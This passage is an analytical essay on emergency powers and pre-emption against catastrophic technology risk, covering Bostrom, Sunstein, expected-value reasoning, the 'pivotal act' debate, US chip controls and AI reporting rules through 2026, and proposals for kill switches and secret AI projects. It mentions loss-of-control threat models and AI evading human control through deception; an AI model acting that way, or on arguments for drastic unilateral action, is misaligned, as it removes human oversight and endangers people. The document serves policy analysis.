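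### Bostrom on pre-emptive action

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent most of his career at Oxford, dropped the requirements that a danger be close and intended when it came to the worst dangers. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he recommended that states keep a "last-resort readiness for preemptive action" because nobody can learn from an extinction by trial and error.

Bostrom illustrated this with nanotechnology, which many futurists then expected to produce microscopic machines that could copy themselves. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built the key device. Destructive machines are much easier to make than defences against them, designs are already on the internet, and other laboratories will soon catch up. Most countries agree to restrict the device and accept monitoring, but a few refuse. Bostrom thought the others should try persuasion first. If that failed, they should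 threaten force and, if necessary, use it. He argued that a government that went ahead without adequate regulation had in effect committed "an act of aggression", since it would be endangering everyone else more than if it had fired nuclear missiles in random directions.

The passage keeps two of the tests from self-defence, that persuasion must come before force and that force must be no greater than is needed to reduce the threat to an acceptable level. He even suggests compensating the people of the country attacked, most of whom would be blameless. But the passage drops the requirement that the threat be imminent, because a visible demonstration of the danger "might itself be the end".

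This is persuasive as a hypothetical case. Anyone who *knew* that a neighbouring government was about to release something that would probably destroy the biosphere, and that nothing milder would stop it, would have a strong reason to act. But Bostrom stipulates that destruction is highly probable, that the defence cannot be ready in time and that force would work. Real governments disagree about these things. His example therefore does not support an attack based on a small or unknown probability, although people who cite the passage could easily miss that.

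He did not apply it to AI either. He listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways the world might end, but he also wanted superintelligence early because it could help control nanotechnology and other dangers. Under his 2002 assumptions, a coalition that destroyed AI projects might have made extinction more likely.

### The vulnerable world

Seventeen years later, Bostrom made a more general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn one yet to luck, since nobody was checking the colours.

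He illustrates a black ball by rewriting the story of Leo Szilard. Making an atomic bomb takes kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industry can produce. He imagines instead that anyone could have made one at home with glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would eventually have failed, because other physicists would have had the same idea. Cities would then have been destroyed, because some tiny fraction of people would want to destroy one, whether out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

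The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. Devastation means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but doesn't claim it is true.

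He sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Home-made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain strong reasons to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first |
| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage that adds up to devastation | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide |
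| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger that careful people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

AI could fit more than one of Bostrom's types of vulnerability. A model that taught novices to make a pandemic virus would be a Type 1 vulnerability. A race to build superintelligence could be Type 2a, as Bostrom says in a note, because a developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to a more careless rival. The two would need different remedies, since watching individuals closely would help against the virus but do little about a race between two governments.

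For Type 1 he considers what he calls preventive policing, the ability to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. In his most extreme version, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software monitors the feed and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 percent of world output. For the other types, and for states that would not police their own citizens, he considers global governance strong enough to make every country comply. For this argument, it need not be democratic or even fully legitimate, and one dominant superpower that could impose a solution in an emergency would be enough.

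He also thinks it may be too late to build these systems once a black ball appears, because a surveillance network takes years to build and the warning could come only days before the disaster. So he considers building the capacity early and leaving it mostly unused. This extends the third step of the argument for emergency powers from a single act to a permanent institution.

Bostrom acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority crush everyone else. He also warns that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never permit the experiments that would expose its mistakes. Keeping the system on standby would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can see the data, but admits that this may not work. He expects that after several attacks with home-made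 nuclear weapons, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean imprisoning 800,000 innocent people along with 8,000 plotters.

Critics sometimes read Bostrom's argument as a recommendation for mass surveillance. A commenter on the forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that he claims only that such surveillance would be necessary *if* a sufficiently terrible technology appeared. This defence is fair, and Bostrom says plainly that the paper does not weigh all the considerations. But the omission is large, because a permanent world tyranny is an existential catastrophe by his own definition, and he had listed one in 2002. The surveillance system could therefore cause the same kind of disaster it was built to prevent. Accepting the whole urn argument does not settle whether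 building the system would raise or lower the total risk.

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), a response to Bostrom's work, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### Precaution against catastrophe

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, had long opposed the strong form of the precautionary principle, under which governments should forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. He argued that, if taken seriously, the principle would forbid everything, including precautions, because precautions carry risks too. For example, a country that closes its nuclear power stations to avoid accidents may burn more coal, and more people may die from the smoke.

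Sunstein made a partial exception for catastrophes in "The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle" (2007), arguing that governments should guard against worst cases even when nobody can say how probable they are. People often fail to grasp how bad a very large loss would be, and politicians put off precautions because the costs come now and the benefits later. He distinguished risk, where people can estimate probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Under uncertainty, spending a good deal to avoid a disaster can be as sensible as buying insurance.

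Sunstein's principle is more cautious than it sounds, because he wanted governments to weigh the cost of a precaution and the new dangers it creates. It is therefore a decent argument for testing models, reporting accidents and preparing ways to switch systems off, but a poor one for bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

Some people go further and suggest that under real uncertainty a government should ignore probabilities and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. Bostrom rejected it in 2002 because extinction is possible whatever anyone does, so every option has the same worst outcome. A government therefore couldn't use maximin to choose between a strike and restraint, since either could end in extinction.

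### The expected-value calculation and how it flips

The argument therefore has to include probabilities again. The expected value of a measure is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an AI project has a 0.1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected loss is 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives. A government measure that cut the chance by a tenth, to 0.09 percent, would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

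By this arithmetic, almost any harm seems justified. The measure could bankrupt an industry, put journalists in prison and kill 10,000 people, and its benefits would still far outweigh these harms.

Now suppose that the measure also has a 0.1 percent chance of starting a war that kills 1 billion people. The expected death toll from this risk is 0.001 × 1 billion, or 1 million, so the government would be expected to kill 200,000 more people than it saved. This small risk reverses the verdict, even though the AI project is as dangerous as before.

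In general, if p is the chance that the project kills everyone and q is the chance that the measure starts the war, the measure saves 0.1 × p × 8 billion lives on average and loses q × 1 billion. It saves more lives than it loses only if q is less than 0.8 × p. The table shows the net expected lives saved.

| | War risk 0.01% | War risk 0.1% | War risk 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk 0.01% | −20,000 | −920,000 | −9,920,000 |
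| Extinction risk 0.1% | +700,000 | −200,000 | −9,200,000 |
| Extinction risk 1% | +7,900,000 | +7,000,000 | −2,000,000 |

Nobody knows which cell describes the real world. Even for superintelligence as a whole, rather than a single project, estimates of the risk collected by the magazine New Humanist in 2025 run from well below 1 percent (Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist) to near certainty (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). The median answer in a 2023 survey of experts was 5 percent. Estimates of the chance that a given act of sabotage would start a great war are no more reliable. The third number, the one-tenth reduction, may be the least certain, because it depends on whether the rival would stop, hide or speed up.

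An American's chance of dying on the road in a given year is only about 1 in 8,000, but that is enough to justify regulating cars. The figure comes from tens of thousands of deaths every year, so officials can see whether a new rule lowers it. A figure of 0.1 percent for an event that has never happened is somebody's judgment. That person could have chosen 0.01 or 1 percent without contradicting any evidence, and either change may reverse the decision about whether to act.

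Counting future people makes the estimates larger but no more reliable. Bostrom (2013) argued in *Existential risk prevention as global priority* that even small reductions in existential risk have "enormous expected value", since extinction would also prevent all future lives. He estimated that there could be 10 million billion or more of these if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years. On that figure, the measure in the example would save an expected trillion lives, far more than the million expected to be lost in the war. But if one such war in ten ended in extinction, the measure would add 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk, exactly as much as it removes, and the trillion lives would cancel out.

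In 2002 Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb that he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under that rule, a war that killed a billion people would count as an "okay" outcome if civilisation could recover. He said that the rule was not absolute and that there were other moral aims. An official who forgot that qualification could treat a billion deaths as a minor loss.

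Errors in these estimates also favor action, because the people who act tend to be those whose estimates are most extreme. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse, and he mentions it in a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Suppose ten governments can each sabotage a project, sabotage would be a mistake, and each government has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The same calculation applies to ten laboratories that each have to judge whether a dangerous system is safe to build, so it is also a good argument for controlling laboratories.

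Governments should still take dangers they cannot measure into account. If a measure could not realistically cause a catastrophe, as with mandatory testing, the war risk in the table falls to nearly zero, and even a low estimate of the danger can justify a moderate burden. The uncertainty counts most heavily against measures that could kill millions if they failed.

### The pivotal act

People in AI safety circles also made a case for drastic action, but by a company rather than a government. They called this a "pivotal act", meaning a single decisive act by a leading AI project that permanently prevents anyone else from building a system that would destroy the world.

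Yudkowsky gave his reasons in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, published in June 2022. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's.) He argued that chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so a careful developer that holds back only gains time. He guessed that two years after the leader could destroy the world, five others could too. If all the big developers refrained together, smaller ones would eventually catch up. A weak, safe system wouldn't help, because it wouldn't stop the others. Stopping them would take a system powerful enough to be dangerous, and its makers would have to get it right on the first try.

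His usual example was the destruction of all the world's graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. He said that he didn't advocate this and used it only to indicate how much power a pivotal act would need. He also said that all the known candidates were politically unacceptable and that he expected them to remain so. The essay is mostly an argument that nobody was on course to carry out any of them safely.

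Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful system that carried out the necessary task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. That follows if extinction is otherwise nearly certain. If extinction were certain, even a plan with a 50 percent chance of killing everyone would save 4 billion lives in expectation. If the chance of extinction were 1 percent, the same plan would kill 50 times as many people in expectation as doing nothing. John von Neumann's case for bombing the Soviet Union had the same structure.

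Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, had already attacked the idea that April in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agreed that badly built AGI could cause extinction and that somebody would probably build it if the world let every project continue. He denied that the first successful laboratory should therefore shut down the rest by force. Such a laboratory, he argued, would do harm long before it acted:

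- It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and they would soon distrust each other as well.
- Rivals would learn of the plan, for example from former employees. They would fear an attack and race harder.
- Once the team had the power, it would feel pressure to use it before anybody could stop it, even if its own system was not safe.

Critch accepted that humanity should have some way of shutting down an AI that is out of control, but he objected to AI companies building and using it. A company with frightening new capabilities could instead show them to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

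His critics thought this was naive. In the comments on Critch's essay, the researcher John Wentworth pointed out that governments had still not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, despite frightening demonstrations of it. He argued that a lone act was many times more likely to succeed than an agreement among all the major governments, even after allowing for the hostility the act would cause. A year later he conceded that he should lose some credit for this prediction, since governments had moved slightly closer to restraining AI.

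Wentworth was right that Critch had listed the drawbacks of the lone act without comparing its chances of success with those of diplomacy. But another commenter asked what the team would do the morning after destroying the chips. Every government would regard the team as an enemy and would start rebuilding the chip factories. To make the act last, the team would need to defeat the world's armies or take control of their governments, and then keep control for years. A supporter replied that destroying the chips would not count as pivotal unless something also stopped people from making new ones, but this more or less concedes the objection. The lone act is no longer obviously easier than diplomacy, because it would require the team to govern the world.

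In June Critch proposed what he called a pivotal process, in which many companies and states would make the change together, each doing part of it. His example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* was a more secure internet with a network of devices that could disable computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would run the network, how it would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He explained that he had made his own example shocking to be frank about how frightening any effective plan would be. His challenge is a good one, and it applies equally to Bostrom's global governance. Still, each participant in a shared process has a chance to notice a mistake and refuse, a check that a single laboratory acting in secret lacks. In 2023 Yudkowsky himself called for governments to enforce a ban, by force if necessary.

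### Who decides

In "Democratising Risk" (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp agreed that studying global catastrophes is vital, but objected to how the field's most influential writers did it, which they called the "techno-utopian approach". This approach combines the study of extinction with the hope that advanced technology will produce vast numbers of future people with transformed bodies and minds. Few people share that hope, and those who do are not representative. Cremer and Kemp feared that governments would use the field's arguments to justify dangerous measures, and they singled out proposals for exceptional action as hazards in themselves. They wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from beliefs about the ideal future, include a wider range of people, and open policy recommendations to democratic decision-making.

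Bostrom's definition of existential risk shows why the separation matters, because it covers more than extinction. He wrote in 2002 that a failure to develop technological civilisation would be an existential disaster, so a permanent ban on AI might count as one. One official could therefore invoke existential risk to close AI laboratories, and another could invoke it to keep them open. They would be disagreeing about what future humanity should aim for, and machine learning experts have no special authority on that question.

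Defenders of the field can correctly reply that nobody needs a utopian philosophy to oppose extinction, since people want their children to live. But this answers only part of the criticism, because wanting to survive does not determine how much freedom people should give up for a small reduction in risk.

A stronger reply is that majorities also get catastrophes wrong. People not yet born cannot vote, and voters seldom reward politicians for preventing a disaster, which was part of Sunstein's reason for precaution. The public can also be too frightened. In New Humanist's account, fear of AI could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers that outlast the fear. A government could learn from a vote whether people accept a measure, but not whether it would work.

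Speed is another difficulty. A parliament cannot debate an attack that will be over in an hour, but it can decide beforehand who may act, on what evidence and for how long. Bostrom's argument is also partly limited, because it supports preventive policing only against acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. Almost everyone condemns destroying a city, but there is no such agreement about training a large AI model.

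Cremer and Kemp's argument also applies to the companies that build AI. If a project has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, its developers are imposing that risk on 8 billion people who never agreed to it. A defender of emergency powers can fairly say that a government that stops the project has a better claim to speak for those people than the company does. That claim is much weaker when a government acts in secret against a project in another country, whose citizens did not elect that government and would be among the first to die if the measure went wrong.

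## Chip controls, reporting duties and proposals for secret AI research, 2022 to 2026

### Chips and the Chinese military

The first large American controls on AI had almost nothing to do with the argument that AI could cause human extinction. On August 26, 2022, the Commerce Department sent the chip designer Nvidia an is-informed letter requiring a licence for sales of its two best AI chips to China and Russia. Six weeks later the department issued a general rule, which took effect in stages between October 7 and October 21. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced chips, computers containing them, or certain chipmaking machines, and officials would normally refuse to grant one. American engineers also needed a licence to help a Chinese factory make the most advanced chips, even if they did not know what the chips were for.

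The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, gave its reasons in the rule itself, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using such chips for military planning and autonomous weapons, for designing nuclear weapons and missiles, and for watching its own citizens. The rule's repeated references to weapons of mass destruction concern those of a rival state. The stated reasons do not include an AI system escaping human control or teaching a novice to make a virus.

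The evidence for the military danger was fairly specific. In 2015 the bureau had blacklisted four Chinese organisations because it believed their supercomputers were being used for nuclear weapons work, and in 2022 it wrote of China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to misuse the chips. Under the last-window reading of imminence, a state must show intent and capacity, among other things, before using force, so they are a respectable basis for a trade restriction.

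For some of the equipment, officials cited an "urgent need" and skipped the public comment period that the 2018 export statute sets for new controls on emerging technology. They invited comments afterwards. Lawyers call this an interim final rule, and the Commerce Department used the same form for chip rules in October 2023, January 2025 and November 2026. Each rule had published limits and applied to every exporter, which made it milder than a letter to one company. But the shortcut, which officials had justified by urgency, became the usual way to make chip policy. Oren Gross had feared that exceptions would become normal in much this way.

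### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In its last full week the Biden administration issued a much broader rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) called it one of the administration's most ambitious economic and technology policies. This time officials did mention catastrophe. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that powerful systems in the wrong hands could help people develop weapons of mass destruction. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) said that AI was giving ordinary people abilities that once required specialised skill, and that malicious people would gain them too.

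Rivalry shaped the rule's design at least as much. Eighteen allies and partners could buy chips freely. Most other countries got a fixed allocation, and officials would refuse licences beyond it. A large American cloud company with blanket approval to build abroad had to keep at least half of its controlled chips in the United States and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside the group of allies. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the rule would keep the infrastructure for frontier training in the United States and closely allied countries. The rule put no limit on training within the United States, although a pathogen designed with AI there would be as deadly as one designed elsewhere.

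The diffusion rule also controlled the weights of AI models for the first time. A company would need a licence to send many countries the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. Models that anyone could download were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best downloadable one. Restricting those weaker models was unnecessary, because a thief would gain nothing from stealing a model worse than a free one. But the exemption also meant that a developer anywhere could remove controls from a whole class of dangerous models by publishing an equally good one.

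The Trump administration abandoned the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security told its staff not to enforce the rule before formally repealing it. According to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These are reasonable complaints about the rule's drawbacks, but the announcement did not address the claim that AI might help someone make a biological weapon.

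In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a more powerful chip than it had been allowed to sell there, if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The next month Commerce published conditions in the Federal Register (2026) that capped shipments of such a chip to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States and required buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users. Selling the chips for a share of the revenue seems more consistent with managing a trade rivalry than with a belief that they might help end civilisation.

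### Renting what one may not buy

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed a licence to obtain advanced chips (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But if a Malaysian company owned the data centre, a Chinese developer could pay to use its chips without importing anything. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler telling Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls. Lawler's bill to extend the controls to remote access had passed the House.

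The administration acted without waiting for the Senate. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, a data centre needs a licence for advanced chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need licences, mostly because of smuggling, although buyers with an American parent company can avoid the requirement.

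The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), calls AI chips "super intelligence" chips but mentions no danger from superintelligence. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around the existing controls.

### What the controls achieved

The controls have slowed Chinese developers, but those developers have still obtained advanced chips through legal sales and smuggling. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits, and Commerce took a year to ban them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips for less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, guessed in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into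 China the year before, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

On the other side, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. He may have been exaggerating, but companies paid smugglers for chips, which suggests they needed them.

Nobody knows how strong Chinese models would have been without the controls. Scarcity pushes engineers to do more with fewer chips, and DeepSeek published many of its methods, which others can copy. By encouraging this efficiency, the controls may have weakened every safety measure that depends on counting chips.

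Slowing a military rival is a benefit in itself, but a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe only if someone uses the time to make AI safer. The chip rules did not require American companies to do so.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required American companies training or planning to train a "dual-use foundation model" to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order defined these models partly by whether they might enable powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to create biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Unlike the chip rules, the order covered both misuse and loss of control, dangers that don't depend on who America's rivals are.

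Until Commerce chose a better threshold, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A leading chip of 2023 could perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need about 96 days to reach 10²⁶. No known model had been trained with that many operations, and outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, at about a fifth of that number.

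Compute is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it is only loosely related to danger. As methods improve, developers can build a dangerous model with less compute, and harmless models will exceed the threshold more often because chips are getting cheaper.

The order relied on the information power in the Defense Production Act for its legal authority. When the reporting began, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public", and that companies "need to meet that bar". Boak (2024) reports these remarks in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* and notes that the tests had no common standard yet.

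Republican lawmakers and free-market groups objected that Congress had passed the Act to supply the military. The Act lets the president collect information needed to administer it or to study whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce had long used this power to survey particular industries. A continuing duty to report safety tests looked more like product regulation. Buchanan's explanation somewhat supported the critics, since checking that a product is safe for the public is not a study of military supply.

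Defenders could point out that the armed forces were going to buy these models and needed to know whether they worked. The Act also gives the president wide discretion, and the reporting duty didn't stop anyone from training or selling models. No court settled the question. The critics seem right that the Act was a poor fit, but the burden was small. When Commerce proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

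A companion proposal in 2024 would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. It relied on IEEPA and a national emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before Commerce had finished its reporting rule.

| | Reasons tied to rivalry | Reasons tied to catastrophe | Outcome |
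|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2022 | Chinese weapons, military planning and surveillance | None | In force, with many changes |
| Reporting duty, October 2023 | Few | Weapons made by non-experts, cyberattacks, loss of control | Revoked after 15 months |
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Keeping frontier training in the US and allied countries | Weapons made by malicious people, cyberattacks | Abandoned before companies had to comply |
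| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Stopping Chinese companies from renting restricted chips | None | In force |

The two measures that officials justified by the risk of catastrophe were gone within four months of the change of president, while the older chip controls survived it. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and partisanship explains much of the difference. Still, the pattern is evidence against the common fear that emergency measures aimed at a shared danger are hard to remove, since a new president acting alone could cancel these. It supports another common fear, that measures aimed at a foreign rival will last, as the sanctions emergencies have.

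### Gladstone's emergency powers

In November 2022 the State Department commissioned a $250,000 study of AI risks from Gladstone AI, a small American company. Gladstone published *Defense in Depth* in March 2024, with a notice that it did not represent the department's views. The researchers had spoken to more than 200 people in government and the AI industry. They grouped the dangers into weaponisation and loss of control, and compared their possible effect on global security to that of the arrival of nuclear weapons.

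Gladstone AI's 2024 report "Defense in Depth" recommended that Congress create an AI agency and make it illegal to train a model above a certain amount of compute without the agency's permission. It also recommended that the government consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. It proposed emergency powers for the executive branch to use if AI became dangerous too quickly for normal rule-making.

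The compute cap and the emergency powers need separate justifications. A statutory cap would be strict but ordinary, like the 1954 rule on nuclear licences, whereas the emergency powers would let officials decide after the fact what counted as too dangerous. Someone who finds Gladstone's warnings convincing could support the cap to reduce the need for the emergency powers.

According to CNN, some people at AI laboratories privately told Gladstone that they saw a 4 to 20 percent chance of an AI incident with "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. Gladstone warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. No such incident happened, but even if the estimates were right, there was an 80 to 96 percent chance that none would, so we can learn little from one year about their accuracy. Congress would have been unwise to use such numbers to justify either action or inaction.

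Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, goes further and proposes a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example would reach it in about a day. Only one international project could train anything larger. It would also maintain a "kill switch", a system for detecting an emergency, alerting officials, and halting training or cutting off a model. Regulators would hold drills to time each step.

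Miotti argues that governments cannot wait until the risks are imminent, because AI improves exponentially. This is a good argument for acting early but a weaker one for emergency powers. If the growth is regular enough to forecast, a legislature can see roughly when models will reach a given size and pass a law before then. The case for a kill switch depends on the possibility of surprises, such as a model that is far more capable than its training compute suggested. Most arguments for emergency powers lack evidence about how fast officials need to move, which drills would at least provide.

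### "Situational Awareness"

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". Miotti and Gladstone wanted limits on how powerful AI could get, but Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, behind locked doors. His argument went roughly as follows:

1. By about 2027, AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.
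2. Huge numbers of copies could then make a decade's progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence.
3. A country with superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over nuclear-armed rivals.
4. American laboratories protected their work so badly that China could steal first the key methods and then the finished model.
5. The US government would therefore have to take charge, probably by 2027 or 2028, and move the core researchers into a secure facility.

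He called this "The Project". He admired the scientists of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and did not think a start-up should control a weapon of comparable importance. In a few words, he dismissed the idea of pausing AI development.

The essay also makes a serious safety argument for secrecy. Aschenbrenner thought that researchers could work out how to control superintelligence, but not during a close race. A country two months ahead would have no time to stop and check its work. With a lead of a year or two, it could spend an extra six months on safety at the most dangerous stage. On this view, secrecy protects everyone because a stolen model would erase that lead.

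The argument is weak on whether the government needs to take over the research. Even if Chinese spies could take whatever they liked from American laboratories, the government could make the companies improve their security and help them do it, as it already does with private companies that build military aircraft. Aschenbrenner may be right that no company can resist a determined state by itself, but that shows only that companies need the government's help. To justify a takeover, he would also have to show that such help had failed or could not work in time.

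### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

Critics of the essay drew on Nathan Sears, a political scientist who had studied how great powers respond to threats to humanity. Sears (2023) distinguished two ways of securitizing such a threat. A government can say that the nation is in danger, which usually leads to military competition and secrecy, or that humanity is in danger, which at least allows rivals to consider mutual restraint. Scholars call the second approach macrosecuritization.

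Sears looked at cases including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and global warming. He concluded that efforts to protect humanity had mostly failed when the great powers put national survival first. After 1945, for example, American and Soviet leaders considered international control of atomic energy, but each side worried more about falling behind the other. They cooperated more successfully on the ozone hole, where neither side stood to gain a military advantage.

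Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class Aschenbrenner's essay as national securitization because it presents the United States as the representative of the "free world" and as under threat from China. Critics also said that the essay could help bring about the race it describes. If each government believes that the other will soon have an unbeatable weapon, a joint project or a pause becomes nearly impossible to negotiate, and the side that is behind has a reason to attack.

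They also doubted that a government would spend its lead on safety. The Manhattan Project is an awkward example for Aschenbrenner on this point. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for hurrying. The project continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for that reason. American officials later overestimated Soviet missile numbers and raced to overcome a Soviet lead that did not exist. A secret AI project would have even fewer people able to tell its leaders that they could safely slow down.

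Sears's evidence has its own weakness. He counted an effort to protect humanity as a failure if states did too little about the danger. But two powers that distrust each other are likely to talk about national security and also to do too little together. Distrust could therefore cause both the talk and the failure, in which case changing the talk would not help much.

Measures taken for national reasons sometimes protect everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that the United States gave up its biological weapons partly to stop rivals acquiring them, and that this made the whole world safer. They think an order to guard model weights against Chinese theft could also make the world safer by keeping the weights from terrorists, and that the choice of measure matters more than whom the government says it is protecting. But they note that in 2024 a commission advising Congress on China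 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. This is the kind of measure that Sears's critics of national security thinking would fear most.

A practical way to tell the two kinds of measure apart is to ask whether a government would be content for its rival to copy the measure. The United States would be safer if China guarded its model weights well, but not if China started a crash programme to build superintelligence in secret.

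### Could Congress classify AI research?

Aschenbrenner's project would require secrecy about its discoveries, as would many proposals that only aim to slow the spread of dangerous methods. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider a law, modelled on the rules for atomic restricted data, that would let agencies classify AI research done outside government. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and both writers favour restrictions on dangerous AI. Their main finding nevertheless weighs against this approach, since they think courts would presume such a law unconstitutional.

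Mark and Scher first consider whether AI research is speech. The First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that train a model, because researchers read and discuss them much as they do academic papers. It probably doesn't protect the model's trillions of numerical weights, since nobody reads those to learn another person's ideas. An order forbidding a scientist to publish a training method would therefore be a classic prior restraint, and the government would have to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage under Justice Stewart's test. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a speculative danger, even an existential one, meeting that test.

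Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licences for releasing models. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to a judge, and the government must justify each refusal. A licensing law that targets dangerous content would also need a compelling purpose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban training and advice for terrorist groups without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher infer that courts could accept future harms as a reason for restricting model releases.

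Mark and Scher's conclusion about classification is probably right, but some of their supporting argument is weaker. They rely heavily on *Bernstein*, a 1990s case about encryption software, for the distinction between algorithms and weights. The appeals court later withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. Stewart's test was also the view of only two justices. In 1971 Congress had not authorised the government to stop publication, and a law classifying AI research would supply that authority, so the government's chances on this point are better than they suggest.

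Its chances are worse on causation. Mark and Scher contrast AI with nuclear research, where the government had direct evidence of what a bomb could do. But Stewart asked whether *publication* would surely and directly cause the harm. Someone who reads about a better training method still needs chips, data, engineers and a reason to do damage, just as a government reading the hydrogen bomb article still needed an industry to build one. *Holder* doesn't solve this problem. It concerned help given to particular terrorist groups, and the Court said that people could still speak independently, which is closer to what a researcher does by publishing a paper.

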